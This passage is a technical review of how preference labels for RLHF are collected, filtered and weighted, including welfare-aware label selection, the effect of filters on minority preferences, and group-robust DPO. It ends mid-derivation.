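Here $p_k$ is model $k$'s probability that people prefer the first answer, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. If half the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the score is 0.37. If they all predict 0.5, the score is zero. Selecting by disagreement alone kept producing near-duplicates, so BAL-PM also favours prompts unlike those already labelled. To learn as well as random selection, it needed 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries.

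The zero score makes sense when everybody is indifferent between the two answers, since more labels would teach the models little. But the models would also all predict 0.5 if half the population firmly preferred each answer, and BAL-PM would then treat the pair as settled. Melo and colleagues assume a single reward shared by everyone. Neither method accounts for who will give the label, so in practice it usually comes from the preference group that supplies most of the labellers.

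*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) extends active learning so that, after picking a text, the method also picks one person to label it. One version chooses the person who has most often given the rarest label so far. Another, semantic diversity, chooses the person whose previously labelled texts are least like the new one. A third, representation diversity, chooses the person whose labelling history is least like everyone else's.

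They tested these on small text classifiers. The table shows results for judging whether a chatbot's answers were safe, with about 73 human labels available for each answer. The F1 score measures accuracy from 0 to 100. The worst-off annotators are the 10% whose labels the classifier predicts worst.

| Who labels each selected text | F1, majority label | F1, worst-off annotators | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
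| Everyone, on the full dataset | 59.0 | 12.3 | – |
| Everyone, most uncertain texts first | 46.2 | 11.7 | 0.1% |
| One random person | 53.2 | 16.7 | 36.8% |
| One person, by semantic diversity | 63.1 | 18.4 | 38.2% |
| One person, by representation diversity | 58.9 | 16.9 | 30.0% |

Much of the gain for the worst-off annotators came from asking one person at a time, even at random. Careful selection added at most 1.7 points in this table, averaged over only three runs. On another measure, representation diversity brought the predictions closer to the worst-off annotators' labels but further from the spread of labels in the whole population.

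The benefits were much smaller on two datasets with only three or four labels per text, where the method had few people to choose from. Van der Meer and colleagues also warn that seeking out rare labels can make the data too sensitive to tiny minorities or to noise. A method that favours annotators with unusual labelling histories may also select careless ones.

### Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition

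Ding and colleagues jointly choose which person to ask and which comparison to ask them about. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), starts with $N$ people, each with a written profile, and $M$ comparisons per person. A base model uses each person's profile to predict the probability $\hat p_{ij}$ that person $i$ prefers the first answer in comparison $j$. The developer has a budget for $B$ human labels and uses the base model's predictions for the remaining comparisons.

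The first step is to measure how well the data represents each person. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. The squared error $(\hat p_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2$ is called the Brier loss. A prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 if the person does choose the first answer and 0.64 if not. If $S$ is the set of comparisons with human labels and $\ell_{ij}$ is the expected Brier loss of the prediction $\hat p_{ij}$, person $i$'s supervision utility is

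$$U_i(S) = 1-\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\notin S}\ell_{ij}}{M}$$

The sum covers the person's comparisons that have no human label. A human label reduces a comparison's loss to zero, so a person whose comparisons all have human labels has a utility of 1. This utility measures the accuracy of the training data, not how much the person benefits from the finished model.

WAPA then combines everyone's utilities into one number, using the $\rho$ family of welfare rules, in which a lower $\rho$ gives more priority to people with low utility:

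$$J(S)=\sum_i \omega_i\,\frac{\big(U_i(S)+c\big)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

For $\rho = 0$, a logarithm replaces the fraction. The weight $\omega_i$ lets the developer favour a chosen target group, regardless of how well the simulator predicts its members. The constant $c$, which Ding and colleagues set to 0.5, keeps the formula defined when a utility is zero. It also reduces the priority given to people with low utility, so choosing its value is partly an ethical decision.

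The true losses are unknown until people answer, so WAPA estimates them with three larger reference models. If $\hat\mu_{ij}$ is the average of their predictions, the estimated loss is

$$s_{ij}=\hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2+(1-\hat\mu_{ij})\,\hat p_{ij}^{\,2}=(\hat p_{ij}-\hat\mu_{ij})^2+\hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat\mu_{ij})$$

The score is high when the base model's prediction is far from the reference models' average, or when that average is close to 0.5. With a base prediction of 0.9 and a reference average of 0.3, the score is 0.57. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.09.

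Finally, WAPA selects the comparison that would raise estimated welfare most, updates that person's estimated utility, and repeats until the budget runs out. It makes all its selections before anyone answers. The gain from one label is approximately

$$\Delta_{ij}\approx \frac{s_{ij}}{M}\;\omega_i\;\big(\hat U_i+c\big)^{\rho-1}$$

where $\hat U_i$ is the person's current estimated utility. Suppose WAPA has to choose between one comparison from person A and one from person B, who have equal priority weights.

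| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility, $\hat U_i$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Estimated loss a label would remove, $s_{ij}$ | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Relative gain at $\rho=1$ | **0.20** | 0.15 |
| Relative gain at $\rho=0$ | **0.143** | 0.136 |
| Relative gain at $\rho=-5$ | $0.20\times1.4^{-6}=0.027$ | $\mathbf{0.15\times1.1^{-6}=0.085}$ |

At $\rho=1$, only the size of the correction matters, so A gets the label. At $\rho=-5$, B's gain is about three times A's, so B gets it. The choice switches from A to B when $\rho$ falls below about $-0.19$, so the logarithmic rule ($\rho=0$) still gives the label to A. Without the shift of 0.5, it would give the label to B.

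Ding and colleagues prove three theorems about the method. One is that maximising average utility can leave a group below a required minimum even when the budget would allow every group to reach its minimum. If the groups don't overlap, some set of group weights fixes this at $\rho=1$, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find those weights. In the proof's example, maximising average utility gives the only label to the person whom the simulator predicts worse. The person left without a label is better served but has a stricter minimum, so the theorem is about meeting chosen targets rather than helping the worst-off.

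Another theorem covers the worst-off directly: if exactly one allocation is best for them, a low enough $\rho$ selects it whatever the weights.

The remaining theorem is that selecting one label at a time gives the highest possible estimated welfare for the budget. This works because WAPA uses each person's most valuable comparisons first and each label raises their utility, so a later label from the same person never adds more welfare than an earlier one. The guarantee holds only for estimated welfare. If the reference models are wrong about someone, the selection may not maximise actual welfare.

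### Results before and after training

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on Roleplay, a dataset of invented people in six collections, and on OpinionQA's survey answers from 3,130 real Americans in four regions. The base model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Human labels covered 20% of the comparisons, though for Roleplay these "human" labels were the dataset's own. The target group was a random 10% of people.

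The table shows supervision utility, in percent, for Roleplay's African collection. The lowest 10% are the people with the lowest utility under each method.

| Selection method | Mean | Lowest 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 82.9 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| WAPA, equal weights, $\rho=1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
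| WAPA, target group's weight doubled, $\rho=-5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Best possible selection for the last setting | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

The first row confirms that the simulator was uneven across people. With 612 comparisons per person, chance alone could put the lowest tenth at most about 2.7 points below the mean, but the actual gap was 4.8 points. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did worse than random selection here, but Ding and colleagues had adapted it from repeated rounds to a single batch.

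WAPA scored highest on all three measures in all six Roleplay collections. In OpinionQA it led on the mean and the lowest 10% in every region. When the target group had double weight, WAPA came second for that group in one region, the South, about one point behind a method that selects comparisons on which the reference models disagree with each other.

In Roleplay, the welfare rule mattered less than the choice of comparisons. With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the lowest tenth's utility by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. In OpinionQA, switching from the first WAPA setting to the second raised the lowest tenth's utility by 0.9 to 3.3 points and lowered mean utility by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The simulator's accuracy varied more between people in OpinionQA than in Roleplay, but each person answered only 30 questions, so chance could explain most of the variation.

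They then used DPO to train the base model on four Roleplay collections. The model reads a person's profile before answering, so it can give different answers to people who disagree. They compared it with one model trained entirely on simulated labels and another trained entirely on true labels. With 20% true labels and the second welfare setting, WAPA recovered 75 to 86% of the gap in average predictive utility between those two models. BAL-PM recovered 50 to 59%, and random selection about 36 to 43%. The results were similar for people whose labels were not in the training data.

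The gap was small, at 1.4 to 1.9 points on a scale of 100, so WAPA's advantage over random selection was 0.5 to 0.8 points. The high recovery rate also depends on the base model. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was over 6 points and WAPA recovered only 28 to 33% of it.

The welfare priorities had almost no effect on the trained models. Across four settings on two collections, no measure varied by more than 0.13 points for people in the training data. At $\rho=1$, doubling the target group's weight lowered the trained model's utility for that group by about 0.1 points. This may be because one model learns from everybody's labels, so one person's label also changes its predictions for others. WAPA's benefit after training thus came mainly from finding the simulator's mistakes, and very little from deciding whose mistakes to fix first.

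Better simulated labels would capture part of that benefit. In the African collection, replacing the base model's predictions with the reference models' average raised mean utility to 85.3 without any human labels, almost as much as adding 20% human labels at random. The lowest tenth reached 83.3, higher than with random human labels. When the reference models also filled in the comparisons without human labels, WAPA's lead over random selection shrank from 4.7 points to 1.6. A developer who already has the compute to run the reference models on every comparison should probably use their predictions as labels too.

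### Synthetic preferences and shared blind spots

Roleplay's profiles are invented, and a language model produced their preferences. Reference models may predict these simulated preferences more easily than those of real people. OpinionQA has real respondents, but Ding and colleagues did not train a model on it. They asked 13 human raters to rank written answers for 96 combinations of profile and prompt. The raters ranked WAPA's answers ahead of those from random selection, with average ranks of 2.30 and 2.75 out of 4, but they were judging what would suit a profile, not what they wanted themselves. An AI judge, DeepSeek, ranked random selection first on the same answers, which is another reason to test the result with people rather than simulators.

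Reference models may also make the same mistakes as the base model. Suppose a person prefers the first answer with probability 0.2, but the base model and the reference models all predict 0.9. The true expected loss is 0.65, but WAPA estimates it as 0.09 and selects other comparisons to label. If this happens on many of the person's comparisons, their estimated utility will also be high, so lowering $\rho$ gives them no extra priority. Using several reference models helps only if they make different mistakes. Occhipinti and colleagues' models came from five families but still shared a tendency to match White, college-educated annotators best.

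WAPA can also allocate labels to people whose choices cannot be predicted any better. Like worst-group loss, Brier loss is high for people who choose inconsistently, even if the simulator's probabilities are exactly right. WAPA may therefore prioritize them over people whose preferences the simulator gets wrong.

To look for people whose preferences are predicted badly, a developer could reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen comparisons from each person. With 50 such labels and Roleplay's average loss, one person's measured utility would have a margin of error of up to about 11 points. Pooling the labels of 20 similar people would reduce that to about 2.4 points, so this check is better at finding badly predicted groups than badly predicted individuals.

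## Filtering preference pairs without deleting minority preferences

Developers often discard some labelled preference pairs, which saves computation and can remove mistakes. But most filters look for labels that a model rates as unlikely, and a minority's sincere choices can be rated just as unlikely as mistakes. Filters for pretraining data have shown a similar bias. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the word blocklist used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

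### Four scores for a preference pair

The most common score is the reward gap $\Delta$, also called the reward margin, which is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. A large positive gap means that the scores strongly support the label, a negative gap means that they contradict it, and a gap near zero means that the two answers score about the same. In one example from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine. Both answers were only questions about what kind of running or program the user wanted, and the gap was 0.0027.

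*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) instead computes the gap by applying the DPO formula to a language model before and after preference fine-tuning. The paper calls this the implicit reward gap.

Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts a label that it has not seen. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the pairs in half, train a DPO model on each half, and compute each model's loss on the half it was not trained on:

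$$\text{Validation loss} = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

They repeat this with three random splits and average the results. They call pairs with a high validation loss "difficult". This loss always falls as DPO's implicit gap rises, so ranking pairs by loss gives the reverse of ranking them by the gap.

Influence measures whether training on a pair would improve the model's predictions on a separate validation set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, approximate it as

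$$\text{Influence}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta; d)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on pair $d$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation set, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that raises a loss fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on the pair also lowers the validation loss. Scoring 5,000 pairs this way took about ten hours for a model with a billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a substitute that takes five minutes. It combines DPO's implicit gap with the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation set.

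### The dispute over difficult pairs

Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. Gao and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and found that including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Leaving those pairs out mattered much more than the order in which pairs were presented. Larger models could handle harder pairs. On another dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

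*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also favours pairs with large gaps. It argues that labelling errors pull a reward model's parameters towards zero, and that selecting such pairs counteracts this. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with three open models.

Qi and colleagues instead keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps. In DPO, the model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so they reason that, among correctly labelled pairs, it learns most from those with the smallest gaps. But their ranking uses the signed gap, so it first selects the pairs whose labels the model contradicts most strongly, which are the pairs Gao and colleagues would delete first.

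In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an "oracle" reward model that gives the true rewards. Easier pairs, those with larger reward gaps, consistently led to better performance, particularly for smaller models. The advantage remained when they added noise to the rewards.

| Study | Pairs kept | Result compared with training on all pairs |
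|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback | Win rate 9–16% higher |
| Deng and colleagues | 10% of UltraFeedback with the largest gaps | Win rate 3–8 points higher |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Easiest 20% | Often as good or better |
| Qi and colleagues | 10% with the smallest implicit gaps | Better in over 67.5% of cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Middle 50–64% by their substitute for influence | Win rate 13.58% higher in relative terms |

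Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of an easy pair. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the implicit gap and the gap from a separate reward model, so a pair can be easy by one measure and hard by the other. They therefore give low priority to a pair if either gap is small.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair's value also depends on the model being trained, and that a pair that helps one model can harm another. Their method selected noticeably different pairs for different model families. They found that pairs with moderate influence were the most useful. Low-influence pairs worsened predictions on new pairs, and high-influence pairs led to overfitting. With Llama-3.1-8B, the selected pairs raised the win rate on UltraFeedback's test prompts from 77.6% to 84.0%, while training on the discarded pairs alone gave 64.3%.

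I think the evidence favours easy pairs for raising average scores, mainly because the oracle study removes the disagreement over how to measure difficulty. But its oracle gives each answer one true reward, which assumes that people's preferences do not differ. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, and its win rates come from AI judges or reward models, so these results cannot show what filtering does to a human minority.

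### Why a score cannot identify a mistake

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 labels on contested pairs, each offering the same kind of choice between A and B. The majority supplies 90% of the labels and prefers A, and the minority supplies 10% and prefers B. Both groups make mistakes 5% of the time.

| | Labels for A | Labels for B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8,550 sincere | 450 errors |
| Minority | 50 errors | 950 sincere |

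A developer who drops every label that contradicts the majority removes 1,400 pairs, of which 950 (68%) are genuine minority preferences. The 50 minority labels that remain are all errors.

A score based only on the prompt, the answers and the label cannot distinguish errors from minority preferences. If a majority member chooses B by mistake and a minority member chooses B sincerely, their records are identical and get the same score. A reward model fitted to these labels predicts A with probability 0.86. Every label for A has a gap of 1.82 and a loss of 0.15, while every label for B has a gap of −1.82 and a loss of 1.97. Filters that keep easy pairs therefore delete the labels for B first. Keeping the 10% with the smallest gaps would instead select only labels for B, a third of them errors, and the model would learn to give everyone the minority's answer.

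If $\eta$ is the minority's share of the labels and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, the probability that a contradicting label is sincere is

$$\frac{\eta(1-\varepsilon)}{\eta(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\eta)\varepsilon}$$

A contradicting label is more likely than not to be an error whenever the error rate $\eta$ is greater than the minority's share of the labels, $\varepsilon$. With a 5% error rate, this is true only if the minority supplies less than 5% of the labels.

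Influence has the same limitation, but it also depends on whose labels are in the validation set. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the choice yet and gives A a probability of 0.5. If the validation set has the same mix of labels as the training set, a label for A has an influence of 0.18 and a label for B has −0.18. If all the validation labels come from the minority, a label for A has −0.225 and a label for B has 0.225. The validation set therefore acts as a reference population, even if the developer did not intend it to.

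In this example, filtering distorts the balance of labels more than the errors do. Without errors, 90% of the labels would favour A, compared with 86% in the uncleaned data and 100% in the filtered data. At a 5% error rate, filtering out the minority's labels causes more distortion than the errors once the minority supplies more than about 4.5% of the labels.

Reward models also tolerate random labeling errors well. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets, and the reward models kept 79 to 95% of their best accuracy. The errors mostly made the models less confident instead of reversing their predictions. Real errors are less evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide to how much cleaning the data can achieve.

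A filter that deletes minority preferences can score well on standard benchmarks. Yeh and Li tested a method that deletes a preference pair when at least four of six public reward models contradict its label. Of the cleaning methods they tested, it produced the highest average reward on all four datasets. On HH-RLHF, the average rose from 6.00 without cleaning to 7.29. But those scores came from another reward model. If that model tends to favor the same responses as the six used for filtering, a language model that has lost the minority's preferences will score higher.

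### Flipping, weakening or keeping the labels that disagree

Developers can do more with contradicting labels than delete them. The next table applies three other treatments to the 1,400 labels for B.

| Treatment of labels for B | Weight on A | Weight on B | Share favouring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 8,600 | 1,400 | 86% |
| Delete | 8,600 | 0 | 100% |
| Flip | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Count at half weight | 8,600 | 700 | 92% |
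| Correct only the errors | 9,050 | 950 | 90.5% |

Flipping is the most damaging to the minority because it turns 950 sincere preferences into evidence for the opposite view. Wang and colleagues flipped labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models and averaged their gaps for each pair, and the average was negative for about 25% of the pairs. Reward models trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest average gaps did worse than guessing on validation data. Models trained on the same pairs with the labels flipped did better.

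One piece of evidence that the low-scoring labels are mistakes is that GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the 500 lowest-scoring validation labels, compared with 95.6% of the 500 highest-scoring. This confirms that the low-scoring labels are unusual, but GPT-4 may share the majority's preferences. HH-RLHF also mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, so some labels that look like mistakes by one criterion may be correct by the other.

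*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts flagged labels to estimate noise in public datasets. Its estimates are 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% for UltraFeedback and nearly 50% in the worst case. A flagged label may still reflect an annotator's sincere preference, so these figures, like Wang and colleagues' 25%, don't measure how many labels are wrong.

Flipping also did poorly when Yeh and Li tested the method with DPO. It gave a lower average reward than no cleaning on three of four datasets. On HH-RLHF, flipping lowered average reward from 6.00 to 5.25, while deleting the pairs with the smallest gaps raised it to 6.33. On this evidence, even a developer who cares only about average reward has little reason to flip labels.

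A gentler approach reduces the weight of suspicious pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, developed one for models that generate images. They use the term "minority samples" for both errors and "valid but niche preferences", and set out to suppress both. In one example, 18 of 25 people preferred the left image, but the dataset's label favoured the right one. The weight of a pair is

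$$W = \frac{1}{1+k\,u}, \qquad u = s\times c$$

where $c$ is high if versions of the model saved during training contradict the label, $s$ is high if their predictions vary, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k = 10$, the value used for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with $u = 0.1$ counts half as much as one with $u = 0$. They call $c$ and $s$ measures of "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", although both come from the model and neither uses any information about annotators.

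The method raised the generator's score on ImageReward, a reward model for images, from 0.16 with ordinary DPO to 0.43. With 20% of the labels flipped, it scored 0.34, while ordinary DPO fell to 0.00. These are good results for fitting common tastes, but random flips imitate errors rather than a consistent minority taste, and an average ImageReward score doesn't measure whether people with such a taste like the images.

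Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) does the reverse and looks for minority preferences among the disagreements. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. They start from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. For each country, they keep the pairs whose labels the global model contradicts, then give each pair the weight

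$$W = \min\big(e^{\Delta_{\text{global}}/\beta},\,1\big)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{global}}$ is the global model's gap, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls, which is not its role in DPO. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of −1 gives a weight of 0.37 and a gap of −3 gives 0.05. SCPO keeps the labels that disagree with the global model but discounts those that disagree most. Oh and colleagues discount them because they argue that stronger disagreement is more likely to be an error, and because they want to avoid teaching the model extreme views.

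The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across the seven countries, with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the global model.

| Training pairs from the country | All of the country's test pairs | Test pairs where the country and global model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | – |
| All, equal weights | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Only those that disagree, equal weights | 46.9 | 63.0 |
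| All, SCPO weights | 61.1 | 18.2 |
| Only those that disagree, SCPO weights | 62.7 | 40.6 |
| Tuned SCPO | 63.4 | 28.7 |

Filtering alone made the reward models worse overall than guessing, and the worked example suggests why. If the minority also labelled 9,000 pairs on which everyone agrees, with the same 5% error rate, the filter would keep the 950 sincere labels for B and 450 errors from the other pairs. It would remove 8,550 labels that record preferences the minority shares with everyone else. The reward model would then be trained only on cases in which the minority and majority seem to disagree.

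The tuned version also keeps pairs where the global model agrees weakly with the label. It did best overall, but barely improved on ordinary training on pairs where the country and the global model disagreed. The untuned version seems more useful for learning distinctive preferences, since it raised accuracy on those pairs from 27.4% to 40.6% without lowering overall accuracy. Oh and colleagues are more cautious, because a high score on those pairs may mean the model has become too biased towards unusual preferences.

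The choice of pairs mattered in another test, where SCPO's weighted filter reached 63.7% overall, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same number of pairs with the same weighting. But filtering did not help with Tülu 3, a larger reward model. Training on all pairs with equal weights gave 62.9%, SCPO's weights alone gave 63.0%, and the tuned combination of filtering and weighting gave 61.8%.

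The differences and the test sets are both small. Some countries may have little more than 20 participants, and only 15% of a country's participants were in its test set. SCPO also requires knowing which country each label came from. Without that information, the same filter would collect the majority's mistakes along with the minority's preferences.

### Disagreement between aspects of an answer

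A single person can have conflicting preferences too, such as wanting an answer that is both thorough and short. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, consider datasets where each label judges one aspect of the answers, such as helpfulness or honesty. They train a small reward model for each aspect and use the others to check each label. For a pair $z$ labelled on aspect $k$, the preference divergence is

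$$\text{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k'\neq k}\Delta_{k'}(z)$$

where $\Delta_{k'}(z)$ is the gap according to aspect $k'$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose one answer won on helpfulness, and the models for three other aspects give gaps of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The divergence is −1.5, which means that the other aspects support the label. With gaps of −0.8, −0.5 and 0.2, it is 1.1, and the other aspects oppose the label. The method keeps the pairs with the most negative values. Because longer answers often win regardless of quality, it also corrects the reward models for length.

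Llama-3.1-8B trained on the best 30% of UltraFeedback by this measure had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.1% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, compared with 21.1% when trained on all the pairs and 19.6% when trained on a random 30%. When the researchers increased the share of conflicting pairs to 30%, the win rate fell to 16.4% with all the data but only to 24.7% with their selection.

The method assumes that conflicts between aspects come mainly from poor data rather than real trade-offs. That may be reasonable for aspects that all contribute to a good answer. Replacing the aspects with preference groups would be a mistake, because the filter would then favour pairs on which the groups agree and discard the choices that distinguish a minority.

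### Separating noise from preference

Asking the same person again can separate many errors from sincere choices. Suppose the developer asks the 1,400 people who chose B to choose again, which takes 14% more labels, and each new answer has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake. About 902 of the 950 sincere minority members would choose B again, but only about 22 of the 450 majority members who had chosen it by mistake. Keeping only the repeated choices would retain 95% of the minority's sincere labels for B, and about 98% of the labels kept would be sincere.

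Asking a different person at random does not help determine whether the first label was a mistake, because the new person would choose B 14% of the time either way. So a majority vote fails here, although it works well for finding errors when everyone has the same preference.

A person's choices across several similar pairs can also help distinguish minority preferences from random choices. On ten contested pairs, a majority member would choose B about 0.5 times on average, a minority member 9.5 times, and someone choosing at random 5 times. A filter could therefore remove random labellers while keeping minority members. The answers would need to appear in random order, because otherwise someone who always clicks on the left could also look consistent.

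Some reliability scores may measure how often an annotator agrees with other people instead of how consistently they repeat their own choices. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a correct label for each pair and a reliability score for each annotator, then uses that score to weight the annotator's labels in training. In the worked example, if the estimated labels follow the majority, a minority member will look 5% reliable and a majority member 95% reliable, although both repeat their own choices equally often.

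*Users as Annotators* (2025) instead filters for attentive users, which raised a model's win rate by roughly 5%. But the paper tested the filter on simulated users, so it is unclear how well the filter would distinguish careless people from people with unusual tastes.

These methods need a record of who gave each label. MultiPref has one, but HelpSteer2 does not. Without such a record, a developer can compare how often labels contradict a model on different kinds of prompt. If the rate is 14% on religious questions and 5% elsewhere, the difference could plausibly come from sincere disagreement or from more errors on harder questions. Even if it comes from sincere disagreement, the comparison doesn't identify which labels are sincere. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation between annotators, calls for datasets to publish each annotator's labels but acknowledges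 that separating real variation from errors remains difficult.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often have no preference to report, and that developers should distinguish missing preferences from differing ones.

Others may like several answers equally. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could select as many acceptable answers as they wanted, and they chose more than one in about 70% of 321 cases and exactly one in 28%. A standard comparison would have forced them to pick a winner, and two people who were happy with both answers could then appear to disagree. Letting people mark a tie would keep some of these cases from being mistaken for errors or minority preferences.

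## Reweighting groups during training

After filtering, a developer must decide how much each group's pairs should count. In pooled training, a group's influence is proportional to the number of pairs it supplied. Developers who recorded which group supplied each pair can change this by setting fixed weights before training, or by adjusting them as they find out which groups the model serves badly.

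### Fixed weights by group size

The simplest correction divides each pair's loss by the number of pairs from its group, $N_g$, so that all $K$ groups have the same total influence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_g(\theta),\qquad \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_g$ is group $g$'s average loss. Ramesh and colleagues use this method as a baseline and call it importance sampling.

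Giving two groups equal total weight stops the majority from outvoting the minority, but it doesn't resolve their conflict. If the majority supplies 800 pairs and the minority 200, each minority pair counts four times as much as a majority pair. Suppose, as before, that the majority prefers A with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.1. Equal weighting lowers the pooled probability of A from 0.74 to 0.50, so the model treats A and B as equally good, although neither group does.

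Unequal weights also make the training data less informative. A standard formula for the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$. If both groups have the same total weight, 800 majority pairs and 200 minority pairs are as informative as 640 equally weighted pairs. With 980 and 20 pairs, the number falls to 78, because each minority pair counts 49 times as much as a majority pair. A mistake in one of those 20 pairs also counts 49 times as much as a mistake in a majority pair.

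The result also depends on how the developer defines the groups. If every group gets equal weight, splitting the majority into two groups cuts the minority's influence from a half to a third.

These weights correct only for the number of pairs. If two groups supply 500 pairs each, the method is identical to pooled training, even if one group's preferences are much harder for the model to learn.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

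Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights by loss instead of size. It looks for the model whose worst-group loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied reweighting groups during training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, mostly on image classifiers. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training images appeared over water, so a classifier could do well on average by relying on the background. Such a classifier failed on waterbirds shown on land, which made up 56 of the 4,795 training images.

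Group DRO alone was not enough, because a large network can memorise its whole training set. Every group's training loss then falls close to zero, leaving no worst group to prioritise, but the network still does badly on new examples from the small group. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation by penalising large parameters unusually strongly or by stopping training early. With these measures, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task.

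Language models are also large enough to memorise a few hundred preference pairs, so the same problem can arise in preference fine-tuning.

### Group-robust DPO, step by step

Ramesh and colleagues applied group DRO to DPO. They first add the group's number or description to the prompt. I write $x_g$ for the combined prompt. In their test on a language model, prompts began with "Opinion of people in (country-name) on:", followed by a survey question.

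Pooled training fails partly because one reward has to fit everybody, but a model that is given the user's group can answer each group differently. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the model is flexible enough and each group's reward is known, maximising the worst-off group's reward minus the KL penalty has the same solution as ordinary RLHF. Under these conditions, improving one group's answers doesn't worsen another's. Worst-group training helps in this setting because real models learn from limited data and share parameters between groups. It corrects uneven learning more than conflicting preferences, and it works only if the model is also given the user's group after deployment.

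The objective is worst-group DPO loss, which they rewrite with a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group:

$$\min_\theta\max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{\alpha}\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta),\qquad \alpha_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g\alpha_g=1$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed the largest loss, and reaches it when all the weight is on the worst group. Training becomes a game in which the weights move towards groups with high loss while the model tries to reduce the weighted loss. Each step works as follows:

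1. Draw one pair at random from all $N$ pairs, and note its group $g$.
2. Compute the DPO loss $\ell$ on the pair and multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta_\alpha N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the pair, with the size of the change multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

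The factor $N/N_g$ offsets differences in group size. A group with a fifth of the pairs comes up in one step out of five, but each of its steps is five times as large. The change to the parameters in step 4 is proportional to

$$\frac{N}{N_g}\;\alpha_g\;\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\;\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_g)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_g)\big]$$

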